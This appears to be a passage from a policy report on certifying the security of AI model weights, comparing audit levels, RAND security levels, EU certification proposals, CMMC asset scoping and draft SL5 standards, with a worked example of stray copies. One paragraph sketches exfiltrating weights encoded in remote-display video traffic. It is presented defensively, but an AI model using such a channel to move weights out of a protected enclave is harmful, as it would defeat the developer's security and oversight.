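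In January 2026 only AAL-1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues described a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given some investment, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if much larger investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

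Auditors could deliver less than this argument calls for. According to the paper, an AAL-1 audit supports few conclusions about the company as a whole, unless the company does little besides develop the one system. Its main tests also measure what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and the results would be the same whether or not someone had stolen the weights. A buyer who cares about theft would need at least AAL-2, and would need AAL-3 to know that auditors had verified the security measures throughout the company.

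### Know-how is harder to contain than weights

Besides model weights, a rival would want to steal algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), is about these insights. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance. A thief who obtained several years' worth of such insights could train new models with much less computing power, while stolen weights provide only the models that already exist.

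Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, reviewed the literature and looked for gaps in existing protection. They identified 44 ways to obtain insights and defined five insight security levels, which match the five classes of attacker in RAND's earlier work on weights. Each level describes what a company would need to stop a given attacker, but the company decides which insights are worth the expense. It could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

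The experts rated threats from human sources and weak internal procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. An employee can accidentally reveal an insight in a conference talk, over dinner or by leaving it visible on a screen. The recommended defense is to divide information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole of anything important. At the third level, this means formally classifying data, running a program against insider threats and separating networks. At the top two levels, researchers might work in shielded, isolated rooms, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on their travel and communications. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

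A certificate for the protection of a developer's insights would have to cover the organization, because insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a company can't put them into a device and send it to a laboratory. Weights differ because a company can gather them onto a limited number of secured servers. An organization audit is one option for weights, but the more a developer centralizes its copies, the more their protection depends on a few machines that a laboratory can test. An organization audit would still have to establish that the developer has centralized its copies. A thief who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their protection for insights on top of protection for the weights.

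### The European Union's "cyber posture" certificates

The European Union has moved toward certifying organizations as well as products. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a framework for certifying digital products, services and processes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 20 January, would replace that act and extend certification to the "cyber posture" of entities, roughly how well an organization protects itself overall.

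The change is mainly meant to reduce paperwork. A company in the EU may have to prove its security under several laws, including NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors such as energy and transport. If the company had a cyber-posture certificate, authorities would presume that it complies with NIS2 and possibly with other laws, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. The European Commission considered making certification mandatory for the most essential organizations but decided to keep it voluntary. It estimated that the proposal and its companion changes to NIS2 could save businesses around €15 billion over five years, though only part of that would come from certification.

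The framework's record is the strongest reason for doubt. The first scheme under the 2019 act, which certifies products against the Common Criteria, took nearly five years to adopt, and political disputes have held up a scheme for cloud services. German industry's position paper on the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, described the development of schemes so far as "impractical, slow, bureaucratic and costly" and said certification should remain voluntary. BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026) called for a permanent role for industry in writing the schemes and asked lawmakers to weigh new duties against those in existing laws. To address the delays, the draft would give ENISA 12 months to prepare a scheme once the Commission requests it.

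In April the European Economic and Social Committee's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), an advisory opinion passed by 193 votes to none, expressly backed cyber-posture certification, with conditions. The committee wanted certification to replace audits rather than add to them, to follow international standards, and to be affordable for small firms. It also warned that ENISA might not have the money or staff for its new tasks. The European Parliament's research service found the Commission's evidence incomplete. According to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*, it questioned whether some policy options were really distinct, and noted that the Commission's own scrutiny board had rejected the first draft of the impact assessment before approving a revised one with reservations.

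The proposal was still a draft in early December 2026. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to agree on it. In May, *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June* (Tar, 2026) reported that Cyprus, then chairing the Council, would soon present a compromise text on certification and that talks would continue under Ireland. In the latest reported change, which concerns suppliers, member states have dropped a plan to name whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they fear Chinese retaliation, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026).

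The requirements for a cyber-posture certificate do not exist yet, so nobody can tell how much one would reveal about an AI developer. The European Commission intends to request the scheme only after the new act enters into force. The scheme's first purpose is to show compliance with NIS2, which lawmakers wrote with critical services in mind, so it may include little that is specific to the theft of model weights.

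### Procedures and attackers

Critics of management-system audits object that auditors check whether a process exists and whether people follow it, but not whether an attacker would get in. The developer in the earlier example promised to review access to its checkpoints every quarter. An auditor can confirm that a manager signed each review, but the manager may have approved all 300 names in five minutes. Even if the manager was careful, a flaw in the storage software may have let anyone on the office network read the checkpoints. A product evaluator would try to exploit the flaw, but ISO/IEC 27001 auditors do not have to attack anything.

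The developer is also free to accept risks, which makes this worse. It can record theft by a foreign intelligence agency as a serious risk, conclude that the defenses would slow its research too much, and have a senior manager accept the risk. If the manager had the authority and followed the company's own criteria, the auditors have no nonconformity to report. The certificate will be valid even though the developer has decided not to defend against the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

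Financial auditing has similar troubles, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a warning. Auditors who concentrate on procedure can miss company-wide problems, and the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less. Auditors failed to prevent disaster at Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed after large frauds. Brundage and colleagues connect such failures with audit firms' reliance on a few big clients. That danger could be acute in AI, where only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so the researchers want to find ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit.

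Defenders of organization audits can answer that attackers often get in through broken procedures. An account that should have been closed months ago is as useful to a thief as a software flaw, and it takes less skill to exploit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires stage 2 auditors to evaluate whether the management system is effective, so a good auditor should question a review of 300 names that took five minutes. This argument is reasonable for disgruntled employees and ordinary criminals, but weaker for intelligence agencies, which can look for flaws that the company's procedures would not reveal.

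A better answer is to add attacks to the audit. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in and combine small weaknesses that a checklist would treat separately. This work is well suited to testing a whole company, where the testers might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to reach the forgotten server and find the checkpoint there. That route crosses every boundary that a product evaluator would stay within. EU financial regulators already require selected banks to undergo such tests on their live systems, generally every three years.

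These tests also have limits. A company changes too quickly for a second team to repeat the attack under the same conditions. No agreed scale like the AVA_VAN points exists for grading the result. If the testers fail, the company learns only that this team failed in the time it had. Testers also have to stay within the law, so they can't bribe an engineer or threaten the engineer's family, as an intelligence agency can.

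Adding attacks would still leave the developer free to accept the risk of theft by a state. To prevent that, a scheme needs requirements that the applicant can't waive. CMMC shows that this is possible, since a contractor can't drop any of its 110 requirements just because a manager is comfortable with the risk. A scheme for AI developers could still certify the company but take its minimum measures from RAND's list for SL3. Certificates held by two developers would then mean roughly the same thing. However, a fixed list goes out of date as attackers learn, and it encourages auditors to tick boxes. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own methods and widen an audit when they find something worrying, which would make certificates somewhat less comparable than a fixed list would.

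## The case for assessing every place the weights are held

A fixed list of requirements does little good if the applicant can choose where it applies. CMMC also restricts that choice by tying the assessment's scope to the protected information, although people often call it an organization-wide certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an assessment covers the contractor's systems that process, store or transmit controlled unclassified information (CUI), the systems that protect them, and any system that is not isolated from them.

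The same rule would suit model weights, which are only as safe as their least protected copy. An assessor who starts from the weights has to ask where every copy is and assess each machine that holds one, including neglected machines.

### CMMC's asset categories

In its *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), the Department of Defense interprets "process, store or transmit" broadly. Opening or printing CUI counts as processing it, having it on paper or in a computer's memory counts as storing it, and carrying it between machines on a USB drive counts as transmitting it. Before the assessment, the contractor sorts its assets, which can be people and buildings as well as machines, into five categories.

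| Category | What belongs in it | What assessors do at Level 2 | What assessors do at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | Whatever processes, stores or transmits CUI | Check all 110 requirements | Check all 24 extra requirements and spot-check the 110 |
| Security protection assets | Whatever protects the systems in scope, such as network administrators, monitoring tools and security operations centers | Check the requirements relevant to what the asset does | Check the relevant extra requirements and spot-check the 110 |
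| Contractor risk managed assets | Machines that could handle CUI, though company policy forbids it | Read the security plan; make a limited check if something raises doubts | Treat them as CUI assets |
| Specialized assets | Equipment that could handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure, such as factory controllers and test instruments | Read the security plan | Check all 24 extra requirements and spot-check the 110 |
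| Out-of-scope assets | Whatever cannot handle CUI, does not protect it, and is separate from the systems that do | Nothing, though the contractor must be ready to justify the exclusion | Nothing, on the same condition |

Level 2 is weakest on the risk managed assets. The contractor doesn't have to separate them from its CUI assets, and any limited check must not noticeably increase the assessment's length or cost. A company can therefore leave a laptop on the same network as its CUI servers and forbid staff to save drawings on it. If the company describes that policy well, probably nobody will examine the laptop.

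Level 3 closes much of this gap. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 3* (2024) treats the same laptop as a CUI asset because it could hold CUI, regardless of the policy. Specialized assets must also meet the requirements unless the contractor isolates them on their own networks. If an old instrument cannot meet a requirement, a separate device such as a proxy can meet it for the instrument. Government assessors only spot-check the 110 basic requirements because an outside assessor must already have passed the same systems at Level 2.

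### How the duties reach suppliers

Companies that receive CUI often pass it on, and the CMMC requirements go with it. A prime contractor must impose them on its subcontractors, which must impose them on theirs, at every tier that handles the information. A subcontractor with only federal contract information assesses itself at Level 1. One with CUI needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment, or an outside Level 2 assessment if the prime contract requires that or Level 3.

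A subcontractor on a Level 3 contract can therefore hold CUI without meeting the 24 extra requirements, unless the Department of Defense requires more in that contract. A scheme for weights should not allow partners a lower standard in this way. A partner's copy of the weights is as complete as the developer's, so a capable thief would target the partner instead.

CMMC also covers outside companies that provide computing or security services. If such a company handles CUI and is not a cloud provider, assessors examine its services as part of the contractor's own assessment. The same applies if it holds only security data, such as logs, configuration files or passwords. A provider with many defense customers can get its own certificate to avoid repeating the examination for each one. The contractor needs a customer responsibility matrix, a document that lists which requirements the provider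 meets and which the contractor must meet itself.

### Weights in place of CUI

A scheme for AI developers could use CMMC's categories but replace CUI with model weights, including every checkpoint. Weights assets would process, store or transmit the weights, and protection assets would guard them. Risk managed assets would be able to hold weights, but company rules would forbid it. Specialized assets might include test benches for prototype chips, where engineers run real models before the chips have all their security features. Everything else would be out of scope if it was separate from the weights.

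A training node, one of the servers in a training cluster, is a weights asset because its accelerators hold weights in memory and it regularly saves checkpoints to storage. The storage and the network between the nodes also handle weights, so assessors would check all three against the full list. Encrypted copies should count too, because a thief who has copied the disk needs only the key to read the weights.

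The key server is a protection asset because it stores that key but not the weights. Assessors would apply only the relevant requirements, which for a key server should be most of them. The server's administrators would also be protection assets, so assessors would ask who they are, how the developer screened them and what each can do alone.

A researcher's laptop could belong in any of three categories. If it holds a checkpoint, it is a weights asset and would probably fail. If it can download checkpoints but company policy forbids this, it is a risk managed asset. Assessors following the Level 2 rule would normally just read the policy, so they could easily miss a researcher who ignored it. The Level 3 rule would be much safer because it would count this laptop as a weights asset too.

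The laptop might instead only display a session running on a protected machine and send back keystrokes and mouse movements. CMMC puts such a laptop out of scope, which is reasonable for drawings but risky for weights. A malicious program on the protected machine could encode the weights as patterns in the video sent to the laptop, which could record them. At 20 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model could in principle leave this way in about five days. A scheme for weights would have to cap the display's output, control what runs on the protected machine, or bring the laptop into scope.

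The payroll system would usually be out of scope. The Department of Defense lists online personnel and accounting services among those that typically neither handle CUI nor contribute to its security. But if the payroll server shares a network with the checkpoint store, with nothing separating them, it could receive weights and would be a risk managed asset. It would become a protection asset if the developer used its personnel records to close accounts automatically when people change jobs. Doing so would be a sensible way to prevent cases like the researcher who moved to sales and kept access to every checkpoint, but it would also give anyone who can edit those records some control over access to the weights.

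### Certificates as parts of a larger assessment

Assessors can't test every encryption library and cloud service that touches the weights. CMMC has the same problem with CUI and relies on other certificates for some parts. For example, a contractor that encrypts CUI to keep it confidential must use a FIPS-validated cryptographic module. At Level 2, assessors start from a score of 110 and deduct one, three or five points for each unmet requirement. A contractor with no encryption loses five points, and one whose encryption isn't validated loses three. The second contractor can still get a conditional status, which CMMC allows for no other unmet requirement worth more than one point.

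For cloud providers that handle CUI, CMMC relies on FedRAMP's Moderate baseline or an equivalent, but the contractor's own equipment that connects to the cloud stays in scope. At Level 3, the provider's FedRAMP status is no longer enough, because 24 extra requirements apply wherever the CUI goes, including the provider's machines. The contractor has to show who meets each one. A scheme for weights could likewise accept a general certificate for the provider's ordinary security, but apply requirements specific to weights, such as caps on output, wherever the weights are held, including the provider's data center.

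Nesting would also fix the main weakness of product certification, its reliance on assumptions about the product's surroundings. Assessors of the larger scheme could use the assumptions in a Security Target as a checklist. They would visit the building, examine the administrators' permissions, trace the weights back to the training cluster, and confirm that the developer runs the version the laboratory tested. They would also have to study the connections between certified parts because, as Brundage and colleagues warned, a system built from secure parts can still be insecure.

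IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems such as those in power stations and factories, divides up the work further. Part 4-2 sets requirements for components and part 3-3 for complete systems. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops its products, part 2-4 covers companies that install and maintain them, and part 2-1 covers the plant owner's security program. A valve controller, its maker's development process and the firm that installs it can therefore each have a certificate, but these certificates don't cover the plant.

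The IEC 62443 standards also distinguish between the security a component is capable of and the security a plant achieves with it. The owner divides the plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and sets a target level from 1 to 4 for each. It can then buy components capable of that level, but if its staff install them badly, the zone will fall short of the target. AI developers could use the same distinction for accelerators and key managers. However, the owner sets the targets after assessing its own risks and could choose low ones, so a scheme for weights would have to fix the target for every zone that holds them.

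### Section 1513 and the pause in CMMC

The US government has begun moving toward such a scheme for AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI systems that the Department acquires. (The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the yearly law that sets US defense policy.) The covered technology includes model weights, source code, training data, and the methods used to develop the system. The Secretary must impose the resulting requirements on every company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology under an agreement with the Department, so a cloud company that only stores the weights would have its own duties.

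Congress wanted the framework to extend existing ones, including CMMC, as far as feasible. The framework has to cover insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft, and give priority to the most capable AI systems. Its strictest requirements should offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for its most sensitive military and intelligence computers. The Secretary has to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. The largest gap is that the section covers only systems the Department acquires, and a developer's most capable model may be one it has not yet sold to anyone.

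Progress on the framework has been slow. Congress set no deadline and asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*. The firm also noted that CMMC itself began with a provision in the 2020 defense act and took years to finalize. No framework appeared to be public by early December 2026. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the Department create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

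Meanwhile, the Department has suspended part of the program that Congress wanted to extend. Alspach's *CMMC* (2026) reports that the July suspension halted a phase that would have made outside assessments mandatory for many contractors from 10 November. The Department kept the self-assessments and began a 60-day review, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, told a conference that more than 1,100 responses had arrived and that over half of the respondents favored the pause, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). By late October the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

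Some of the complaints would matter less for AI. Davies said that CMMC had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard," but the companies that build the most capable models are large, and their weights are worth far more than a typical contractor's drawings. Davies also argued that CMMC protects data but does little to keep a manufacturing line running through an attack. That criticism applies to any asset-based scope. An assessment designed to stop theft of weights could miss an attacker who alters a model or shuts down the cluster that trains it, so a scheme would need separate requirements for those dangers.

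### Drafts from the SL5 Task Force and NIST

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has gone furthest in working out an asset-based scope for weights. It works with security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data center operators, and wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of its standard, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. It adds instructions for AI developers to controls that many organizations already use. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with new security features.

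The draft puts the weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks for training, inference and anything else that needs direct access to the weights. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Only tested and signed code may run there, so researchers cannot write and try out programs inside it. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The wider SL5 Network surrounds the enclaves, and researchers and AI models use it to run experiments that do not need the weights. This network may link several sites but has no connection to the outside world.

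The draft's rule for what belongs inside is stricter than CMMC's. Any system with network access to protected information has to be in a Red Zone, a physically hardened area with no wireless devices, where visitors without the highest internal clearance need an escort. The draft has no equivalent of CMMC's risk managed laptop, which assessors only read about. Even a display-only laptop would have to be in a Red Zone if it gave access to the SL5 Network.

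Thiergart and colleagues rely on other certificates for some requirements, much as CMMC does. Links between facilities would need two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, each with a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. If one device has a flaw, the other should still protect the traffic. Developers would also have to test a sample of their accelerators before accepting them, and pass security requirements down to their suppliers' suppliers.

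The draft is a standard but not yet a certification scheme. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve each facility, so outsiders would still have to take the company's word. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help, or whether encryption can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. If it can't, developers might be unable to train one model across distant data centers. A developer also could not serve the public from the SL5 Network, because nothing in it may be publicly accessible. The draft is mainly meant for developers whose models do AI research internally, so the most valuable copies never serve customers.

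*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, divides an AI data center's computing environment into zones for computing, storage, access and management. These zones would help assessors trace the weights. Accelerators load the weights in the computing zone and save checkpoints in the storage zone, outside requests arrive through the access zone, and administrators control the machines from the management zone.

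Guo and Tomlinson also point to places that a list of servers could miss. For example, an accelerator's memory may still hold traces of one customer's data when the next customer starts using it. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and update the machine remotely. It runs independently of the server's operating system, so an attacker who takes it over may bypass defenses that assessors have checked on the server. An asset-based rule would cover the controller as well as the server.

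The July 2026 NIST draft, which was open for comment until 25 September, analyzes threats and suggests solutions but sets no requirements for an assessor to check. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. They found that established standards and guidelines for AI data center security were lacking, and they intended their analysis as groundwork for developing them.

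### Shrinking the enclave

The Department of Defense openly allows contractors to make their assessments cheaper by confining CUI to an enclave, and its guide repeats NIST's advice that a company can isolate CUI to avoid raising security everywhere else. A firm with thousands of computers might put a few dozen in an enclave, have them assessed and leave the rest as they were. An AI developer could do the same with its weights, and skeptics could fairly ask whether anyone could learn anything about the company's security from such a certificate.

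A certificate with such a small scope would be weak evidence about the company's overall security, but it could still be strong evidence about the security of the weights. Confining the weights to a few machines reduces the number of places they can be stolen from and must be defended. RAND recommended it for that reason, independently of certification. A developer that wanted a small assessment would have to delete stray checkpoints, cut off unnecessary access and move researchers onto protected machines, all of which make theft harder. Under an asset-based rule, the developer would have to move the weights to narrow the assessment, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 allows it to narrow the scope without moving them.

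This reply depends on the weights staying inside the enclave, and CMMC is weak at checking that. Contractors do not have to document out-of-scope machines, and assessors do not examine them. If an engineer copied a checkpoint before the developer built the enclave, an assessor who looked only inside would not find the copy. A scheme for weights would need assessors to also search outside the boundary, starting with storage systems and machines powerful enough to run the model. Weights are easier to search for than drawings because the files are large, though a thief can compress or split them. Assessors could also test the limit on what leaves the enclave, which would help them judge the risk of future leaks but would not detect past ones.

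A strict enclave may also tempt people to work around it. Researchers who can't try out code near the weights, or who have to wait for a disk to arrive from another site, have a reason to keep a copy elsewhere. So assessors would still need to interview staff and read access records, as an organization's auditors do.

A developer could also shrink the assessment by defining the asset more narrowly, which would not improve security. Harper reported complaints that the government marks CUI inconsistently, which leaves defense contractors unsure what is in scope. Weights raise similar questions, such as whether the rule covers a compressed copy, a version that a customer has fine-tuned, or last year's model. The SL5 draft protects models above a capability threshold, but the developer sets that threshold. An outside body could set it instead, and could extend the rule to every checkpoint of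 a covered model and every version made from its weights, unless the developer showed that a particular version was too weak to need protection.

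## One model's weights in five environments: which copies each certificate reaches

An asset-based scope works only if someone can draw a boundary around the weights and keep every copy inside it. That would be hard for a hypothetical developer whose model has one trillion parameters (individual weights). At two bytes per parameter, each copy takes up 2 terabytes (TB). The developer has 10 checkpoints saved during training, 6 versions fine-tuned by its researchers, and 4 replicas (running copies) that serve its own staff. Another 200 replicas serve the public through its API, 60 of them on rented cloud servers, and a partner company runs 20 more at the partner's own site. Together, these 240 copies take up 480 TB and are spread over all five environments that RAND considered.

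| Environment | Copies | Size | Certified inference server | ISO/IEC 27001, API only | Audit of the whole developer | Asset-based scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training (checkpoints) | 10 | 20 TB | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research (fine-tuned versions) | 6 | 12 TB | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internal deployment | 4 | 8 TB | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public API | 200 | 400 TB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
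| Partner's site | 20 | 40 TB | Yes | No | Through supplier controls | Yes |
| **Total reached** | **240** | **480 TB** | **224 at most** | **200** | **220, plus 20 indirectly** | **240** |

A certificate for the inference server leaves out the checkpoints and fine-tuned versions on the training cluster and the research machines. Even the figure of 224 assumes that every replica runs on the exact server version the laboratory tested. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in accelerator memory, points out that inference has to run on many kinds of hardware, including rented accelerators in shared data centers. If the 60 rented servers used a different accelerator from the certified one, the certificate would cover only 164 copies. A FIPS 140-3 certificate for the module that holds the keys would cover none, because the weights never enter the module.

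An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate limited to the API covers the 200 public replicas. It omits the 4 internal ones, even if they run the same software on the same kind of server, because the developer's own staff use them. An audit of the whole developer also covers those 4, the checkpoints and the fine-tuned versions. For the partner's 20 copies, the auditors can read the contract and check whether the developer reviewed the partner's security, but they have no right to enter the partner's data center unless the contract grants it. They also work from samples, so they might inspect the machines running only a dozen of the 220 copies in scope.

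An asset-based scope covers all 240 copies because it applies to the weights no matter who has them. If a researcher copies a fine-tuned version to a laptop for weekend work and doesn't record it, the laptop is in scope, but the assessor will not examine a machine nobody has mentioned. The file can be made small enough for many laptops. RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per parameter, which would shrink this one from 2 TB to 500 GB.

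A copy can also be in scope without getting much protection. Hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so developers save checkpoints to avoid restarting a long training run. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of widely used standards, found that those standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them. The standards it reviewed include ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-171, the source of CMMC Level 2's requirements. If a scheme for AI developers borrowed both CMMC's scope and its requirements, assessors would examine the 10 checkpoints against requirements not written for checkpoints. FAI recommends that developers treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, with strong controls on access and tampering.

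### Why the percentage misleads

The server certificate covers 93 percent of the copies, the API certificate 83 percent, the developer's audit 92 percent and the asset-based scope 100 percent. Even 93 percent coverage is weaker than it looks, because a thief needs only one copy and can choose which to steal. Safeguards built into the stolen copy don't help much either. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief could remove them with relatively few training examples, keep the model's full capabilities and distribute the result at scale.

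Suppose that thieves have a 0.01 percent chance per year of stealing any particular certified replica, and a 2 percent chance for each of the 16 copies that the server certificate misses. (These figures are invented too.) If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy in a year is

1 − (0.9999²²⁴ × 0.98¹⁶) ≈ 29 percent.

Without the 16 uncertified copies, the chance of a theft would be about 2 percent, so these 7 percent of the copies account for nearly all the risk. If the developer brought the 10 checkpoints up to the standard of the replicas, coverage would rise to 97.5 percent, but the chance of a theft would still be about 13 percent. If all 240 recorded copies met the high standard but thieves had a 20 percent chance of getting the copy on the laptop, coverage would be 99.6 percent and the chance of a theft about 22 percent.

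Real thefts would not be independent, because the 200 public replicas share software and administrators and a single flaw might expose them all. A thief who has one replica also has no use for the other 199, so for this purpose they are closer to one target than to 200. Buyers would therefore learn more from a certificate that listed each kind of place where the developer keeps weights and stated which ones the assessor had examined. Besides the laptop, the example has at least six: the checkpoint store, the research machines, the internal servers, the developer's own API servers, the rented API servers and the partner's site.

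The server certificate may still be a sensible first step. *CloakLM* rates inference as a high-risk phase because it spreads copies across many outside machines, while training clusters tend to be more uniform and more tightly controlled. A certified server could remove much of the risk from those copies, but the certificate can't show that a thief has no easier way to steal the weights elsewhere.

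### Stray copies in practice

Some of the less secure copies that RAND warns about are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copy, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't spent enough to protect them. Others are leftovers, such as old training checkpoints or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

The real cases RAND cites come from outside AI. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs copied personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel onto a laptop, which a thief then stole. Uber kept backups of user databases separate from the systems that ran its service, in a less secure environment that attackers broke into. In 2017 an employee of London's Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street. It contained confidential security plans, including patrols, camera locations and measures to protect the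 Queen.

In another case, which RAND classifies as a configuration error, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data in 2023 through a cloud storage access token that let people read more than Microsoft intended. That is enough to hold 19 full copies of the model in the example. The data included backups of employees' workstations, so if a researcher at an AI company had kept a checkpoint on a workstation, the backup system could have made another copy without anyone deciding to.

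None of these cases involved the theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is modest reassurance, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said AI developers sometimes still kept stray copies of weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

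### Controlling copies before certifying them

RAND's lower security levels show how a developer can gradually get its copies under control. At SL1, the developer keeps at least most of its weights with standard cloud providers and trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company devices and networks. At SL2, it may store weights only on servers with access control and encryption, so the laptop copy would break the rules. Nobody may copy the weights into an ordinary file on an ordinary file system. The developer must also keep the decryption keys in a key management system and never send readable weights over public or unencrypted channels. That last rule matters for developers that train one model across several data centers, because attackers can try to intercept traffic between the sites.

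SL2 still allows unrecorded copies. Researchers may copy weights to another internal server if it meets the same requirements, and the developer must either block noncompliant copies or regularly search its network for them. Allowing unrecorded copies is hard to reconcile with RAND's advice to centralize all copies, which RAND calls a prerequisite for many other controls. A developer at SL2 might not know exactly how many copies it has, although it should be able to show that none are on laptops.

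In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own impression and that no company had published it. If some developers still had weights on laptops, they had not met this part of SL2.

SL3 makes a reliable inventory possible. The developer stores weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, such as one each for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, have to approve each act of copying the full weights. Each approval covers a set number of copies, and the system records the copying. RAND suggests allowing no more than 20 people to make copies. In the example, the developer might approve "up to 200 replicas for the public API" in one decision, and an assessor could check the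 running machines against that decision.

At SL3, even authorized researchers have to work through a narrow interface, a server that limits output, or an isolated network. RAND suggests giving at most 100 people access to the output-limited server and 50 to the isolated network. It admits that many existing research methods would break these rules. For example, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) gives users full access to the weights.

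Experts disagree about such limits. Some of those whom RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND hoped that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because researchers who can get results without reading the weights have less need for access. If hundreds of people have to be able to read and copy the weights, the developer can define a boundary for certification but can't be confident that every copy has stayed inside it.

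In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues set a stricter rule that two people must authorize any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted group of staff. One way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic secret between the two, so that neither can act alone.

A certificate can't mean much until a developer has controls like these. The claim that an assessment covers all 240 copies depends on that count being right, and a developer that doesn't control copying can't be sure it is. An assessor should therefore test the inventory first. They could log in with an ordinary researcher's permissions, try to copy a checkpoint and see whether the system blocks the attempt. They could also plant a harmless file that looks like a checkpoint on a research server and time how long the developer takes to find it. RAND describes a related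 way to catch thieves, a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it, though many of its experts doubted that such traps work.

Proposals for international agreements on AI face the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring how people use a model is difficult because monitors would have to watch every running copy. It suggests confining the weights to the data center that trained the model and perhaps a few others, with security that another party could verify.

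### When someone else runs the machines

The developer knows where the 60 rented replicas and the partner's 20 are but does not control everything around them. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared AI data centers, in which each party depends on the others for something it can't check alone. Model owners need to protect their weights, users need to keep their data private, and the operator has to protect the data center from malicious code that its tenants might bring in.

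The usual division of control depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Owner of the hardware | Administrators | Control of the keys | Left out of the developer's certificate | Left out of the other party's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud servers | Cloud provider | Provider's staff for the machines, developer's staff for the serving software | Usually the developer, often through the provider's key service | The provider's buildings, firmware and staff | The developer's permissions, software and key settings |
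| Model hosted as a cloud company's own service | Cloud company | Cloud company's staff | The service has to be able to decrypt the weights | Nearly everything after the developer hands over the copy | The developer's other copies and the transfer itself |
| Partner's own site | Partner | Partner's staff, though they may be locked out of the software that holds the weights | The developer, if keys go only to machines that pass remote attestation; otherwise the partner | The partner's building, network and staff | The design and updating of the developer's software |

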